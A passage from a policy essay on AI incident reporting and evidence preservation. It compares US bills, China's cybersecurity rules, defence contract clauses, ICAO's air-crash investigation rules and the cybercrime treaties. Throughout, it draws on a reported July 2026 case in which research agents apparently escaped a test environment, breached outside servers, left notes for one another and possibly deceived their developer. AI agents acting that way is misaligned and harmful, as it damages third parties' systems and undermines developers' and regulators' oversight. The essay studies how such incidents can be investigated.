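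This example shows a problem with demanding reporting triggers. Arnold and Llerena object that a company often cannot tell whether an incident involved deception until somebody has investigated, although reporting is meant to produce that information. An investigation also needs evidence, and here only the transcripts could show whether the agents had tried to deceive OpenAI. If OpenAI had deleted them on 14 July, it would have had no basis for filing a report, and nobody could have proved later that one was required.

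SB 53's definition also leaves out losses of control that do not cause death or bodily injury, which is most of them. The law may therefore not have covered any of the earlier losses of control that California alleges in its complaint.

### What a state report contains

Even if the incident had been reportable, the report would have provided little evidence. California's SB 53 allows 15 days for a report, so OpenAI could have waited until 4 August. The report must give the date, why the event qualifies, a short plain description, and whether the event involved internal use of the model. OpenAI's voluntary statement of 21 July came sooner and was probably no less informative. SB 53 requires developers to keep for five years any text they redact from their published safety documents, but it has no similar rule for incident logs.

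Arnold and Llerena say officials would need to know how hard the test environment was to escape, what prompts and incentives the agents had, how their safeguards differed from those of released models, how OpenAI detected and stopped the attack, and whether it had seen similar events. They recommend that laws cover more incidents, including ones inside a company that cause no harm, and that agencies receive powers to investigate and update the rules.

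They would also give companies more time. If quick reporting would interfere with stopping an attack, a company could send a simple notice first and a full report afterwards. This is reasonable, since engineers should not be writing to regulators while agents are still inside another company's servers. But every extra week makes a preservation duty more necessary, because the first things engineers change are the network settings that would show how hard the environment was to escape.

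They also warn that if a company must report only what its risk assessments reveal, and no rule sets how thorough those assessments must be, the company has a reason to do fewer of them. Likewise, if a law protects only existing logs, a cautious lawyer may advise the company to create fewer.

### Two bills in Congress

None of the federal proposals had become law by early December 2026. Representatives Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. *Congress moves at tech pace* describes the act as the core of an earlier and much longer draft, the Great American AI Act.

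The bill's July text would have made many more events reportable. Unauthorised access to a model's weights would have counted even if nobody was injured, as would "loss of control", which the bill does not define. A developer would have had 72 hours to report an incident after learning facts that supported a reasonable belief that one had occurred. If OpenAI had formed such a belief on 5 July, when staff found the administrator-level break-in to Artifactory, it would have had to report to the government by 8 July, three days before the agents first stole files from Hugging Face. But OpenAI's staff apparently misread the signs, and a duty that depends on belief does not help much in that case.

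The FRONTIER Act contains no duty to preserve evidence of an incident. It does contain several retention rules for other material:

- The developer keeps the full report of its yearly compliance audit for as long as it has a frontier model deployed, plus five years.
- It keeps anything it redacts from a published report for at least five years.
- The largest developers must also hire a licensed "independent verification organization" to assess their safety measures. Both keep the unredacted assessment and the materials supporting it for at least five years.

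The last of these could preserve incident evidence indirectly, because the government may order an extra assessment after a critical safety incident. The assessor has a right to unredacted records, staff and systems, and its supporting materials would have to be kept for five years in two places, one of them outside the developer's control. No other AI law or bill in the table gives an outsider its own copy. The requirement covers only what the assessor collected, and files that the developer deleted before the order would be gone. It also applies only to companies that have revenues above $5 billion and have spent at least $10 billion on AI development over three years.

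The July text handles secrecy sensibly. A developer may impose reasonable security rules on the assessor, narrowly tailored to protect trade secrets, but the assessor must describe any material limit on its access. Similarly, METR obtained from Anthropic the right to disclose redactions. The separate compliance auditors would have weaker terms, because the developer could forbid them to take notes or copy anything.

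The bill would also let the Commerce Secretary suspend the use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. Such an order could stop the reruns that investigators need, although the bill allows the Secretary to exempt them. The bill does not make the order require that the suspended model be preserved, but one added sentence could fix that.

The AI Incident Reporting Act, which Representative Moran introduced in June, would require reports in an even wider range of cases. It covers models that try to deceive evaluators, evade oversight or gain unauthorised access to systems, as well as certain dangerous capabilities and incidents that only luck prevented. It exempts behaviour that appears solely in a test designed to elicit it, provided that the model is not in production use and the behaviour does not indicate how the model would behave in production. The July attack would very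 probably have been reportable, because it went well beyond anything ExploitGym was designed to elicit. The developer would have seven days to report and would then have to add to the report as it learned more.

This bill does not require anyone to preserve evidence either. The Commerce Department could inspect records and issue subpoenas, but only to check whether a developer had complied with the reporting rules. Those powers might not cover an investigation into why training had made a model persistent.

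It does address the fear of liability that discourages companies from documenting incidents. Nobody could use a report, or material created solely to prepare it, as evidence against the developer in court, though plaintiffs could prove the same facts from other records. Governments could use the information to reduce a danger or enforce the reporting duty, but not for any other enforcement.

This protection would probably make reports more candid. But it would also make the original logs more important, because they may be the only admissible proof of what the report describes. A company could tell the Commerce Department everything and then let the logs expire, as long as no lawsuit was foreseeable. Congress could prevent this by protecting the report only if the developer keeps the records it is based on.

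### Later proposals and the states

The July text of the FRONTIER Act would have overridden state laws on incident reporting. Office of Representative Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* names the California, New York and Illinois statutes as the targets. The override had no end date, whereas the clause in the Great American AI Act would have lasted three years, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The July text lists transparency, auditing and reporting, but not record-keeping, so a state law that only required developers to preserve evidence might have remained in force. The Act would have overridden a state law giving auditors access to model weights. General laws would have stayed in force, including the consumer protection law that Alabama used for its subpoena.

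The news outlet Transformer reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) that Trahan's revised bill would no longer override stronger state laws and would set no binding federal safety standards. States would therefore be free to add their own preservation duty.

One newer proposal, the SAFE AI Act, goes further in other respects. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) announces the bill, which would include mandatory incident reporting and civil penalties. The announcement does not mention preserving evidence, and the sponsors are still seeking advice on the wording. Transformer reports that the draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies. An evaluator already on site could ask for a copy of the evidence on the first day of an incident, which might be more effective than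 a retention clause. Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start.

Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, Targeted News Service reported. The bill would require developers to get government approval before releasing an advanced model. The approval process could give the regulator a record of the model before any incident. But OpenAI's research model had not been released, so there might have been no such record of it in July.

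A bipartisan bill in Congress would create a board to investigate cyber and AI incidents (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*). If the board began work weeks after an incident, it would rely on others to have preserved the evidence, so it would benefit more from a preservation duty than any regulator with staff on site would.

### China's log and reporting rules

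China has no single AI law, but its cybersecurity rules apply to AI companies because they operate networks. Since 2017 the Cybersecurity Law has required network operators to monitor and record how their networks run and what security incidents occur, and to keep the relevant logs for at least six months. These duties apply whether or not an incident occurs. No American law discussed here requires AI developers both to create records and to keep them.

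The law was not written with AI agents in mind. Network logs record connections between machines, logins and similar events, so they would help establish when an agent reached an outside server, as Hugging Face's own logs did. They might not include the prompts, the model's reasoning or the checkpoint that was running.

China's national measures on reporting cybersecurity incidents took effect on 1 November 2025. They rank incidents in four grades and require reports for the top three. An incident can reach the third grade by causing direct losses of more than 5 million yuan or leaking the personal data of more than a million people. Operators of critical infrastructure must report within one hour and most other companies within four, which are shorter deadlines than those in the United States and Europe.

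The report must include a preliminary analysis of the cause, clues for further investigation such as the attack path, and the steps the operator has taken to protect the scene of the incident. Because the operator must report those steps within four hours, it has to at least consider protecting the scene before wiping a machine. The measures do not define the scene or specify how long the operator must protect it. After dealing with the incident, the operator has 30 days to send a full account of the causes, the damage and the lessons.

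A company may not find out much in four hours, so first reports will often be wrong, which makes it more important to preserve the scene. The measures also allow a lighter penalty, or none, for an operator that had reasonable protections in place and reported properly. China thus encourages candid reporting through leniency, while the AI Incident Reporting Act would do so by keeping the report out of court.

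The trigger concerns harm to networks, information systems and data, so a model that helped someone make a weapon, or deceived its developer in a test without damaging anything, would probably fall outside it. Separate rules from 2023 cover generative AI services offered to the public. A provider that finds a user using its service for illegal activity must act against the user, keep the relevant records and report the activity. The authorities can also require the provider to explain its training data and algorithms. These rules exempt technology that a company develops without offering it to the public, so an incident like OpenAI's could fall outside them for much the same reason as in Europe.

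All of these powers belong to Chinese authorities. The six-month rule would help a foreign investigator only indirectly, by making it likely that some logs still exist when a request arrives.

### Cybersecurity rules that require preservation

American cybersecurity law offers working models for combining a duty to report incidents with a duty to preserve evidence. One is DFARS 252.204-7012, the clause in the last row of the table, which appears in many Defense Department contracts. A contractor that discovers a cyber incident affecting protected defence information must report it within 72 hours. It must also preserve images of all known affected systems, and relevant monitoring and network traffic data, for at least 90 days after the report. During that time the Department can request the material or decline it. The Department can also demand access to further information or equipment for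 forensic analysis.

Congress took a similar approach for critical infrastructure in 2022. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act requires companies to report incidents within 72 hours and preserve relevant data, and leaves the details to a federal rule. The rule that the government's cybersecurity agency proposed in 2024 would require companies to keep data for two years, including log entries, memory captures, forensic images and network data. Like preservation letters, it would not make a company create records that it did not already have.

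A clause like the Defense Department's would have suited the July incident fairly well. It would have required OpenAI to copy the compromised Artifactory service on 5 July, and the compromised machines before staff reinstalled them later that month. The 90-day preservation period, counted from OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July, would have ended on 19 October, two months after METR's last visit. At the storage prices estimated earlier, keeping disk images of 30,000 agent machines for three months would have cost about $22,500.

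The clause would still need changes for AI. It was written for cases where intruders steal documents, so it does not mention weights, checkpoints, transcripts or reward signals, and a disk image of an agent's machine would not contain the model that controlled it. Ninety days is also short for foreign authorities, who may need that long to work out whom to ask. But an AI law could usefully copy the idea of a fixed time limit, because it makes the government decide by a set date whether it wants the evidence, and the company does not have to keep everything indefinitely.

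## Aircraft accidents: custody settled before the crash

In 1951, governments adopted rules on who keeps the evidence after an air crash, as Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the main treaty on civil aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency with 193 member states, maintains the rules and published the latest version in *Aircraft Accident and Incident Investigation* (2024). Annex 13 is the most complete international agreement on accident evidence, and it gives foreign investigators rights that WHO's scientists did not have in Wuhan.

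Some of the provisions are standards, which a government must follow unless it notifies ICAO that it does things differently. Others are recommendations.

### From the crash to the final report

The standards set out a sequence:

1. The country where the aircraft crashed must protect the evidence and keep the wreck in safe custody for as long as the investigation needs it. It must photograph or otherwise record anything that might disappear.
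2. It must promptly notify the countries where the aircraft was registered, where its operator is based, and where companies designed and built it.
3. Any of those countries may ask that everything stay undisturbed until its representative has inspected it. The country of the crash must comply as far as is practicable, but it may move wreckage to rescue people, prevent a fire or remove a danger.
4. The country of the crash investigates, or delegates the work to another country or a regional body. Its investigator-in-charge has unhampered access to the wreckage and recorders, and control over them.
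5. The investigating country must have the flight recorders read without delay. If it lacks the equipment, ICAO recommends using another country's.
6. The other countries normally get 30 days to comment on the draft report. The investigating country must either adopt the substance of their comments or, if they prefer, attach them. It should publish the final report within twelve months if it can.

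Custody has no fixed end date, unlike the 90 days in the American defence contract clause. The annex also deals with cases where police and safety investigators both want the only original recording, a conflict that any AI inquiry would face. A court official can carry the recording to the laboratory, so the court keeps custody while the safety investigators read it.

What a foreign government may see depends on its connection to the flight:

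| Country | Whom it may send | What that person may do |
|---|---|---|
| Registry, operator, design or manufacture | Accredited representative | Examine the wreck, see all relevant evidence, attend the reading of the recorders, receive documents, discuss causes |
| One that supplies information, facilities or experts on request | Accredited representative | The same, though the investigating country may limit this to the matters it helped with |
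| One whose citizens died or suffered serious injuries | Expert | Visit the site, see facts approved for public release, follow progress, receive the final report |

The manufacturer takes part through advisers to its government's representative, so its engineers can explain the aircraft to the investigators without having custody of the recorders.

The investigation aims only to prevent further accidents and must be separate from any proceedings over blame. The investigating country may not release cockpit voice recordings, witness statements, medical details or the investigators' own analysis for other purposes unless a designated authority decides that the benefit outweighs the likely harm to future investigations.

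### Flight 752

On 8 January 2020 Iran's Revolutionary Guard shot down Ukraine International Airlines flight 752 minutes after it left Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. Annex 13 therefore gave custody of the evidence to the government whose forces had caused the crash. Iran's investigation board was part of the civil aviation authority, although the annex requires the board to be independent of that authority.

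Iran did not protect the crash site. The Government of Canada's *The Downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752* (2021) draws on photographs of bulldozers working there within hours of the crash. Foreign journalists who arrived on the morning of 10 January found most of the wreckage gone and no cordon. For three days, Iranian officials denied that a missile had hit the aircraft, and some blamed an engine fire, although an Iranian airline pilot had reported seeing missiles to the Tehran control tower.

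The recorders fared better. Iran's Aircraft Accident Investigation Board's *Preliminary Report* describes both as damaged but their memory parts as in good condition. But the annex does not define "without delay", and FlightGlobal reported nearly six months of political impasse over the analysis. French investigators began reading the recorders in Paris on 20 July, 194 days after the crash, with colleagues from the affected countries present. The recorder data survived the wait, but server logs on a 30-day deletion schedule would have been deleted by then.

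The recorders showed a normal flight on its approved course. At 06:14:56 the voice recorder picked up a sound like a detonation, and the flight data recorder stopped. The voice recorder ran for another 19 seconds while the crew tried to control the aircraft. Neither device recorded the three minutes before impact.

This was enough to rule out an engine fire, an explanation Iran had already abandoned, but it could not explain why anyone fired. Iran's final report of March 2021 attributes the launch to a missile unit misaligned by 105 degrees, which made an airliner climbing away from the airport look like an incoming threat. The operator supposedly tried to contact the command centre, but the message did not get through. The evidence for this would be in the missile unit's data and the centre's recordings, which the Iranian military held. Canada's team could not confirm that the operator had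 sent the message.

*Release of Iran's final safety investigation report into the downing of PS752* (Fox and Van Themsche, 2021) gives the assessment of Canada's Transportation Safety Board, which found the misalignment plausible but noted that Iran had provided no evidence for it. Iran's board maintained that military activities lay outside an Annex 13 investigation. The Canadians disagreed but could not force it to examine them.

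### What the other countries could compel

Canada lost 55 citizens, which entitled it only to appoint an expert. Iran went further, allowing Canadian investigators to spend six days in Tehran and later attend the reading of the recorders in Paris. But Iran never granted their repeated requests for the higher status, so they could not listen to the voice recording or directly access the flight data.

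Canada got further through Ukraine, which had full rights as the country of registry and of the operator. In February 2021 Ukraine took on a Canadian investigator as a technical adviser and shared the draft report. But Annex 13's confidentiality rules prevented the safety board from passing what it had learned to the Canadian government's own team, which had to work from published videos, other public material and classified intelligence. As at Sverdlovsk, outside evidence established what had happened much better than why it had happened.

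A country that objects to another's conduct can go to ICAO's governing council and then to the International Court of Justice, but the process is very slow. Canada, Sweden, Ukraine and the United Kingdom brought the shootdown before the council in January 2024. The council decided in March 2025 that it could hear the case, and Iran appealed, according to the International Court of Justice (2025). Interfax-Ukraine (2026) reported that the four countries filed their reply to the appeal on 27 March 2026. By then, more than six years after the crash, the parties were still arguing over whether the council had jurisdiction.

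That same day, ICAO's council amended Annex 13 to deal with conflicts of interest. New guidance suggests that a government in Iran's position delegate the investigation, invite observers, or publish verified facts early. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2026) describes the delegation as voluntary. The amendment also deletes "available" from the rule that investigators must have unrestricted access to "all available evidential material", because authorities could use the word to justify withholding material. According to ICAO, the changes apply from November 2028. They would probably have made little difference in 2020, since a government willing to bulldoze the crash site was unlikely to volunteer for outside scrutiny.

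Flight 752 is an extreme case, but the law firm DAC Beachcroft observes that crashes in conflict zones or involving suspected hostile acts make up a disproportionate share of the investigations that never produce a full public report. Annex 13 works best when the investigating government wants to know the answer, though it still has some effect when the government does not. After Flight 752, foreign investigators were present when the recorders' data was downloaded, and Iran had to publish an account that others could criticise in detail. But Iran admitted responsibility because of Canadian intelligence and residents' videos, which did not come from the Annex 13 process.

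### When the manufacturer holds the data

Car crashes have no equivalent system. In the 2019 Autopilot crash in Florida, the police held the car's control units but relied on a Tesla technician to read them. The other copy of the crash data was on Tesla's servers. If the car had been an airliner, a public authority would have been in charge of reading the recorder, and Tesla's engineers would have attended as advisers.

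The case, Benavides v. Tesla, went to trial in 2025. The driver, George McGee, had bent down to look for a dropped phone while the car travelled at about 62 mph. In August the jury found Tesla 33% responsible and ordered it to pay $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla's lawyers called the case against the car a concoction and said the driver had accepted responsibility from the first day (*Value the Markets' Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $200 million*).

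In February 2026, Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict (Claims Journal, 2026). Tesla's appeal is pending before the Eleventh Circuit appeals court. In July, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) and other business groups urged that court to throw out the verdict, arguing that it expands product liability and that the punitive award is excessive. These arguments do not concern the missing data, so the appeal may do little to clarify what a manufacturer must keep.

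An AI developer has more control over the evidence than Tesla did. Tesla's customers had a second copy in their cars, but the transcripts of an agent that runs in the developer's own data centre may exist nowhere else.

### What an AI recorder would have to capture

Annex 13 can assume that recorders exist because a separate annex to the same convention requires aircraft to carry them. A flight data recorder keeps a fixed list of measurements and overwrites the oldest, usually after about 25 hours. A similar device for AI agents would be software, and its list could start with what METR found missing or unreliable in July 2026:

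- the exact version of the model and its settings;
- everything the agent received, including instructions and replies from its tools;
- the agent's written reasoning;
- each command that a machine executed, with its exact time, in a tamper-evident log that the agent cannot write to;
- the credentials and network permissions that the agent held;
- alerts from monitoring systems, and what staff decided to do about them.

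Flight 752 is why the evidence to be kept includes records of staff decisions. The aircraft's recorders worked, but the explanation for the crash was in a military command centre. Likewise, a perfect set of agent transcripts would not show why OpenAI's on-call staff let the ExploitGym run continue after the alert of 27 June.

A 25-hour recording is long enough for an aircraft because people notice a crash right away, but AI incidents can go unrecognised for weeks. OpenAI's agents began leaving notes for one another in May, and the company did not connect its agents to the Hugging Face attack until 20 July. A recorder would have needed to keep about 90 days of data to cover both the notes and the attack.

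Storing 90 days of all agent traffic at a large developer would be expensive but feasible. On the assumptions used earlier, it would take 36,000 terabytes and cost about $900,000 a month. Privacy is a bigger objection than cost, so a more sensible rule would require 90 days for a developer's internal tests and for agents with powerful hacking tools, and a shorter period for everything else.

### Where does an AI incident occur?

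Suppose an American company's agent, running in an Irish data centre, disables a hospital network in Kenya. Under Annex 13, the country where an aircraft crashes leads the investigation, but the evidence from this AI incident would be spread across all three countries.

| Country | Nearest role in Annex 13 | Evidence it could secure |
|---|---|---|
| Kenya | Country of the crash | The hospital's logs, witnesses, proof of the harm |
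| United States | Country of design | Weights, training records, transcripts, staff |
| Ireland | Country hosting a drone's pilot station | Server disks, compute records, network traffic |

From 26 November 2026, Annex 13 extends to certain remotely piloted aircraft and treats the pilot station and its data link as evidence. The country where the aircraft crashes still leads the investigation, even if the pilot station is in another country. By analogy, Kenya would lead the AI investigation.

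That is fair to the victims, but the country leading the investigation would not hold most of the evidence. An air crash investigator usually controls the wreck from the first day, whereas Kenya would control only the hospital's logs. Annex 13 obliges other countries to hand over relevant information that is available to them, which may not include a private company's files. Giving the United States the lead would solve that problem, but the US government might want to protect an important company.

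It seems better to decide custody of the evidence separately from who leads the investigation. Once any affected country gives notice, every country where evidence is located should require the custodian to preserve it unaltered, and the governments can then argue about who leads. If there are victims in forty countries, the developer's country is the most practical default lead. Similarly, under Annex 13, the country of registry leads when an aircraft crashes outside any country's territory, but no country registers AI models in that way.

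Two changes would make that default more acceptable. Countries with victims should get the rights of accredited representatives, which Canada sought but was denied. Delegation should also be compulsory, rather than encouraged, if the developer's government ran the system or contributed to the incident.

### Should safety evidence stay out of court?

ICAO shields records because people who expect disclosure may stop talking openly to investigators. OpenAI's behaviour in 2026 gives this some support, if California is right that its subpoenas produced little compared with what METR saw. But OpenAI cooperated with METR, subject to a right to redact, even though METR could not protect it from lawsuits. A legal shield may therefore help less than its supporters expect, at least when a company is under public pressure.

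Benavides v. Tesla is an argument against keeping crash data out of court. The plaintiffs obtained the data because they sued and hired an expert to recover it. If the law had barred such data, they would have had only Tesla's statement that it had none.

The two positions conflict less if only the material investigators produce is shielded. Annex 13 requires governments to direct requests for records to the original source and recommends that investigators keep only copies, so a litigant can still ask the airline for its maintenance files. American law makes a similar distinction for the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent agency that investigates air crashes. Nobody may use the board's accident report in a lawsuit for damages, but its investigators' factual reports are generally admissible.

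An AI agreement could follow the same pattern by protecting staff interviews, draft findings and the investigators' analysis, while leaving logs, transcripts and weights available to the courts. An agent's written reasoning should be treated like flight data, even though it resembles a cockpit voice recording, which Annex 13 protects strictly. That protection exists largely so that crews will keep speaking freely, a reason that does not apply to a model.

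Any shield also depends on someone else pursuing the wrongdoers. Iran said it had indicted ten people over flight 752, but as of June 2021 it had not published their names or the evidence against them. Where prosecutors and courts disclose so little, the public may only ever see an inquiry that does not assign blame.

### An accident board for AI

Proposals for an AI version of the NTSB are at least a decade old. In 2016 the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman called for a National Algorithms Safety Board in *The dangers of faulty, biased, or malicious algorithms requires independent oversight*. The board would review plans for major systems, monitor them in use and investigate their failures. The bipartisan bill for a cyber and AI review board is narrower and concentrates on incidents.

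The NTSB is an attractive model because it does not regulate the companies it investigates and so has no past approvals to defend. It can issue subpoenas, and it lets manufacturers contribute technical staff to an investigation while keeping their lawyers out.

The United States has tried something similar for computer security. The Department of Homeland Security set up the Cyber Safety Review Board in 2022, without subpoena power. In its best-known report, the board examined how hackers linked to China had read American officials' email on Microsoft's cloud in 2023. It could not establish how the hackers had stolen the signing key that let them in. Microsoft had already said that it had no logs showing the theft because of its retention policies. In January 2025 the department dismissed all the board's members while they were investigating another intrusion.

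Subpoena power would not have recovered logs that no longer existed. An AI board would therefore need a mandatory recorder and an automatic duty to preserve evidence at least as much as it needed investigators. It would also need to be established by statute so that a department could not dissolve it. It would still have no direct authority over a foreign developer's servers.

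## Cybercrime treaties and government channels: preserving data held abroad

A government investigating a crime already has a way to get files on a foreign developer's servers preserved. The Budapest Convention, published as the Council of Europe's *Convention on Cybercrime* (2001), obliges its members to preserve computer data at one another's request. The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 European countries, separate from the EU, but countries on other continents can join the treaty. It had 82 parties in June 2026, according to the Council of Europe's *State of signatures, ratifications and accessions to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2026).

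### Freezing data and handing it over

The convention separates freezing data from disclosing it. A freeze can be quick because the files stay where they are and the requesting country does not see their contents. To read the files, that country must use mutual legal assistance, the formal procedure through which one country's authorities collect evidence for another's. In *International cooperation on electronic evidence in criminal proceedings*, a briefing paper for the Irish parliament, McLaughlin (2026) notes that this procedure has proved too slow and ineffective for electronic evidence.

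The process works as follows:

1. Under Article 16, every member gives its authorities the power to have specified data preserved quickly. If they do this by ordering whoever holds or controls the data to keep it intact, the order can last up to 90 days, and a country may allow renewals. The holder must also keep the order secret for as long as national law requires.
2. Under Article 29, another member can ask for such a freeze. Its request must name the offence under investigation, summarise the facts, specify the data and their connection to the offence, and explain why preservation is necessary. It must also give whatever is known about who holds the data or where.
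3. The country that receives the request must act "expeditiously" and keep the data for at least 60 days.
4. Within that time, the requesting country should file its full request for disclosure under Article 31. The data then stay frozen until the other country decides on it.

Article 35 also requires each member to run a 24-hour contact point, so that investigators know whom to call in urgent cases.

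A country can refuse to freeze data if it regards the offence as political, or if it thinks complying would probably harm its sovereignty, security, public order or other essential interests. It normally can't refuse just because the conduct is legal under its own law, but a member may reserve the right to do so for offences outside the convention's own list if it expects to refuse disclosure later for the same reason. A country can refuse disclosure on wider grounds, including any in its own law.

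This is a much stronger tool than the letter that fifteen American states sent to OpenAI, because a foreign government has a treaty duty to act on the request. But the convention does not define "expeditiously", and it covers only data already stored. McLaughlin cites a 2024 report by Eurojust (the EU's agency for judicial cooperation) and a network of cybercrime prosecutors and judges, which concluded that such tools need minimum retention periods to be effective.

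### The United Nations convention

The UN General Assembly adopted its own Convention against Cybercrime in December 2024, after Russia first proposed such a treaty. It had 72 signatories on the day it opened for signature in Hanoi in October 2025, and it takes effect 90 days after the fortieth ratification (Help Net Security, *72 states sign first global UN Convention against Cybercrime*). By 4 December 2026 it had 96 signatories but only three ratifications (Propp 2026, *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse*), so it does not yet oblige any country to preserve data.

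The UN treaty's preservation rules closely follow Budapest's. Article 25 covers domestic orders, Article 42 covers requests to other countries, and the periods are the same 90 and 60 days. The main difference is that Budapest's powers extend to electronic evidence of any criminal offence, while the UN treaty covers only the offences it lists and others that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years. That threshold comes from the definition of "serious crime" in the text that the Council of the European Union circulated as *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime* (2025).

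| | Budapest Convention (in force) | UN convention (not in force) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Party | Has not signed |
| China | Not a party | Signed in October 2025, not ratified |
| Russia | Not a party | Signed in October 2025, not ratified |
| EU members | All except Ireland, which signed in 2002 but had not ratified by May 2026 | 18 of 27 have signed, none has ratified |

The Dutch Treaty Database's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime* and its later updates list the signatures. Russia's government plans to submit the treaty, with reservations, to parliament by the end of 2026, according to Meduza's *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against ‘extremism’*. The EU itself has signed, and in June its member governments approved joining.

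The United States and China, the countries with the leading AI developers, have no cybercrime treaty in common. They have a general agreement on legal assistance in criminal matters, but it dates from 2000, before the Budapest Convention introduced fast freezes on data.

Only Qatar, Azerbaijan and Vietnam have ratified the UN treaty. All three rejected the clause that would let another member take a dispute to the International Court of Justice. Vietnam also declared that it will apply the treaty on the basis of cooperation agreements with other countries and the principle of reciprocity. Such conditions could make a ratification of little use to a foreign investigator.

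### Could the UN treaty be misused?

According to the research organisation Global Initiative, many critics outside government object to the treaty's sweeping approach to sharing evidence and collecting data, which could affect privacy and fundamental freedoms. The definition of a serious crime strengthens this objection because it depends on the length of the sentence, which each country sets for itself. A government that punishes criticism of its leaders with five years in prison could ask another member for a critic's data, which could include years of private conversations with a chatbot.

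The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1347* (2026), by contrast, calls the safeguards robust. Members can refuse to cooperate if their own law forbids it or if refusal is necessary to avoid discrimination, and the EU considers that no member may opt out of the human rights provisions. These safeguards should work well when a democracy receives a request from an authoritarian government, but they do little when two authoritarian governments want to help each other.

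Governments may also expand the treaty before anyone has used it. In *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* (2026), Anjum and Abdalla describe proposals for an additional protocol, which governments are due to discuss in January. China wants to make it a crime to spread false information intentionally with AI. It also suggests holding companies liable for providing technical support, advertising or payment services that they knew or should have known criminals were using. Russia's longer list includes the criminal use of AI and a general clause on intentional unlawful acts that cause substantial harm through computer systems. The EU, Britain, Norway and New Zealand have urged restraint, and Anjum and Abdalla point out that the treaty already applies to crimes committed with AI.

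Neither set of proposals would help accident investigators much. Russia's general clause still requires intent, and an AI agent can cause serious harm without any person intending it. China's "should have known" standard is closer to negligence, but it applies to services that criminals use.

### An example with three countries

Suppose a developer in country A runs an AI agent on rented machines in a data centre in country B. The agent breaks into a hospital's network in country C and disables its patient records. All three countries belong to the Budapest Convention, and their officials are competent and willing to cooperate. The hours below are invented because the treaty sets none.

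| Time | Event | Evidence secured |
|---|---|---|
| Hour 0 | The hospital loses its patient records | None |
| Hour 1 | The agent's temporary machine in B resets | None, and the machine's memory and disk contents are gone |
| Hour 3 | Police in C open an investigation into illegal access and order the hospital to preserve its data | The hospital's logs |
| Hour 6 | Technicians trace the attack to the data centre, and C's contact point sends B a request | No more yet |
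| Hour 10 | B orders the data centre's operator to preserve specified data | Network records, job records and any surviving disks |
| Hour 14 | B identifies the developer, and C sends A a request | No more yet |
| Hour 24 | A orders the developer to preserve specified data | Transcripts, prompts, settings and the model version, if C listed them |
| Day 60 | The freezes can start to lapse unless C has requested disclosure | All of the above, if C has filed in time |
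| Months later | A and B decide whether to disclose the data | Possibly copies for C |

C could therefore secure most of the important evidence within a day, but it could not yet read anything held in A or B. It would lose the contents of the temporary machine unless somebody had configured the machine to save them.

The step at hour 14 is uncertain. Article 30 requires B to disclose enough traffic data to identify a service provider in another country that helped transmit the communication, but a developer that only rents machines may not count as such a provider. Article 26 allows B to volunteer the developer's name but does not require it to.

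Tracing the attack could also take far longer than six hours, as it did in July 2026. If C needed five weeks to find the developer, any logs on a 30-day deletion schedule would be gone. C could shorten this delay by asking B for a broad freeze first and narrowing it later, as long as B accepted the data as "specified".

Gaps in membership also weaken these treaties. In the earlier example of an American developer, an Irish data centre and a Kenyan hospital, only the United States belongs to the Budapest Convention. Ireland has not ratified it, and Kenya has been invited to join but has not done so. The Dutch Treaty Database had recorded no Kenyan signature of the UN convention by late September 2026. Kenya could still ask for help, but Ireland would have no duty under either treaty to preserve the server disks.

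A hospital in France would fare better. Since 18 August 2026, EU rules have let authorities in one member state send preservation orders straight to service providers in another, without additional approval from a judge there. A provider that disobeys can be fined up to 2% of its worldwide turnover. McLaughlin reports that Ireland expects its providers to receive more than 300,000 preservation or disclosure orders a year, because many technology companies have their European headquarters there. Irish legislators doubted whether the planned office had enough staff to process them.

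### When nobody is suspected of a crime

C has to name an offence in its request. Illegal access is an offence under both treaties only when someone commits it intentionally, and in this example perhaps nobody did. In the July attack, there is no known evidence that anyone at OpenAI told the agents to break into Hugging Face.

The Budapest Convention makes companies liable when poor supervision allows someone under their authority to commit a crime for their benefit. The offender must be a "natural person", meaning a human being, and the convention's drafters in 2001 had no reason to think about software that chooses its own targets.

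C can probably still get the data frozen. Police often open an investigation to find out whether a crime has taken place, and the treaty requires a summary of the facts rather than proof. C could also investigate a different offence, such as negligently endangering patients. Under Budapest, A could then refuse only if it had made the reservation described above and had no similar offence, or if it claimed a political or security ground. Under the UN treaty, the offence would also need a maximum sentence of at least four years.

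The treaties do not help if C's interest is only in safety. Suppose the hospital's backup system worked and no patient suffered. A health regulator that wanted to know how close the agent had come to killing someone could not use either convention, because both limit these powers to criminal investigations and proceedings.

C's prosecutors might then be tempted to open a criminal case mainly to save the logs. That would work, but it would mix the safety inquiry with blame, and Annex 13 requires the two to be kept separate for air accidents. It would be better to let a safety authority request the same kind of freeze through the same contact points, without alleging a crime.

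### When the evidence is a model

Both treaties probably cover model weights, because they define data as any representation of facts, information or concepts in a form suitable for computer processing, including programs. Article 16 allows orders against anyone who holds the data, so an AI developer can receive one whether or not it counts as a communications company.

The new EU orders are narrower. They apply to subscriber, traffic or content data stored by or for a service provider, according to the law firm Matheson's *Ireland at the centre of the e-Evidence package*. A customer's conversation with a chatbot should qualify as content. Weights that a developer keeps in rented storage might also qualify as content, since the developer is the storage company's customer. An unreleased research model on the developer's own machines, like the one behind most of the July attack, is much harder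 to fit into these categories.

C would also have trouble specifying what to preserve. A hospital's logs might show an internet address and a series of commands, but not which checkpoint was running or what the developer calls it. If an update has since replaced the version that caused the harm, a request for "the model" might preserve the current version instead. C could ask for every version that ran on the identified machines between two stated times, plus the records linking each version to its jobs. With a standard list of AI evidence, agreed in advance, police in a small country would not have to work this out urgently.

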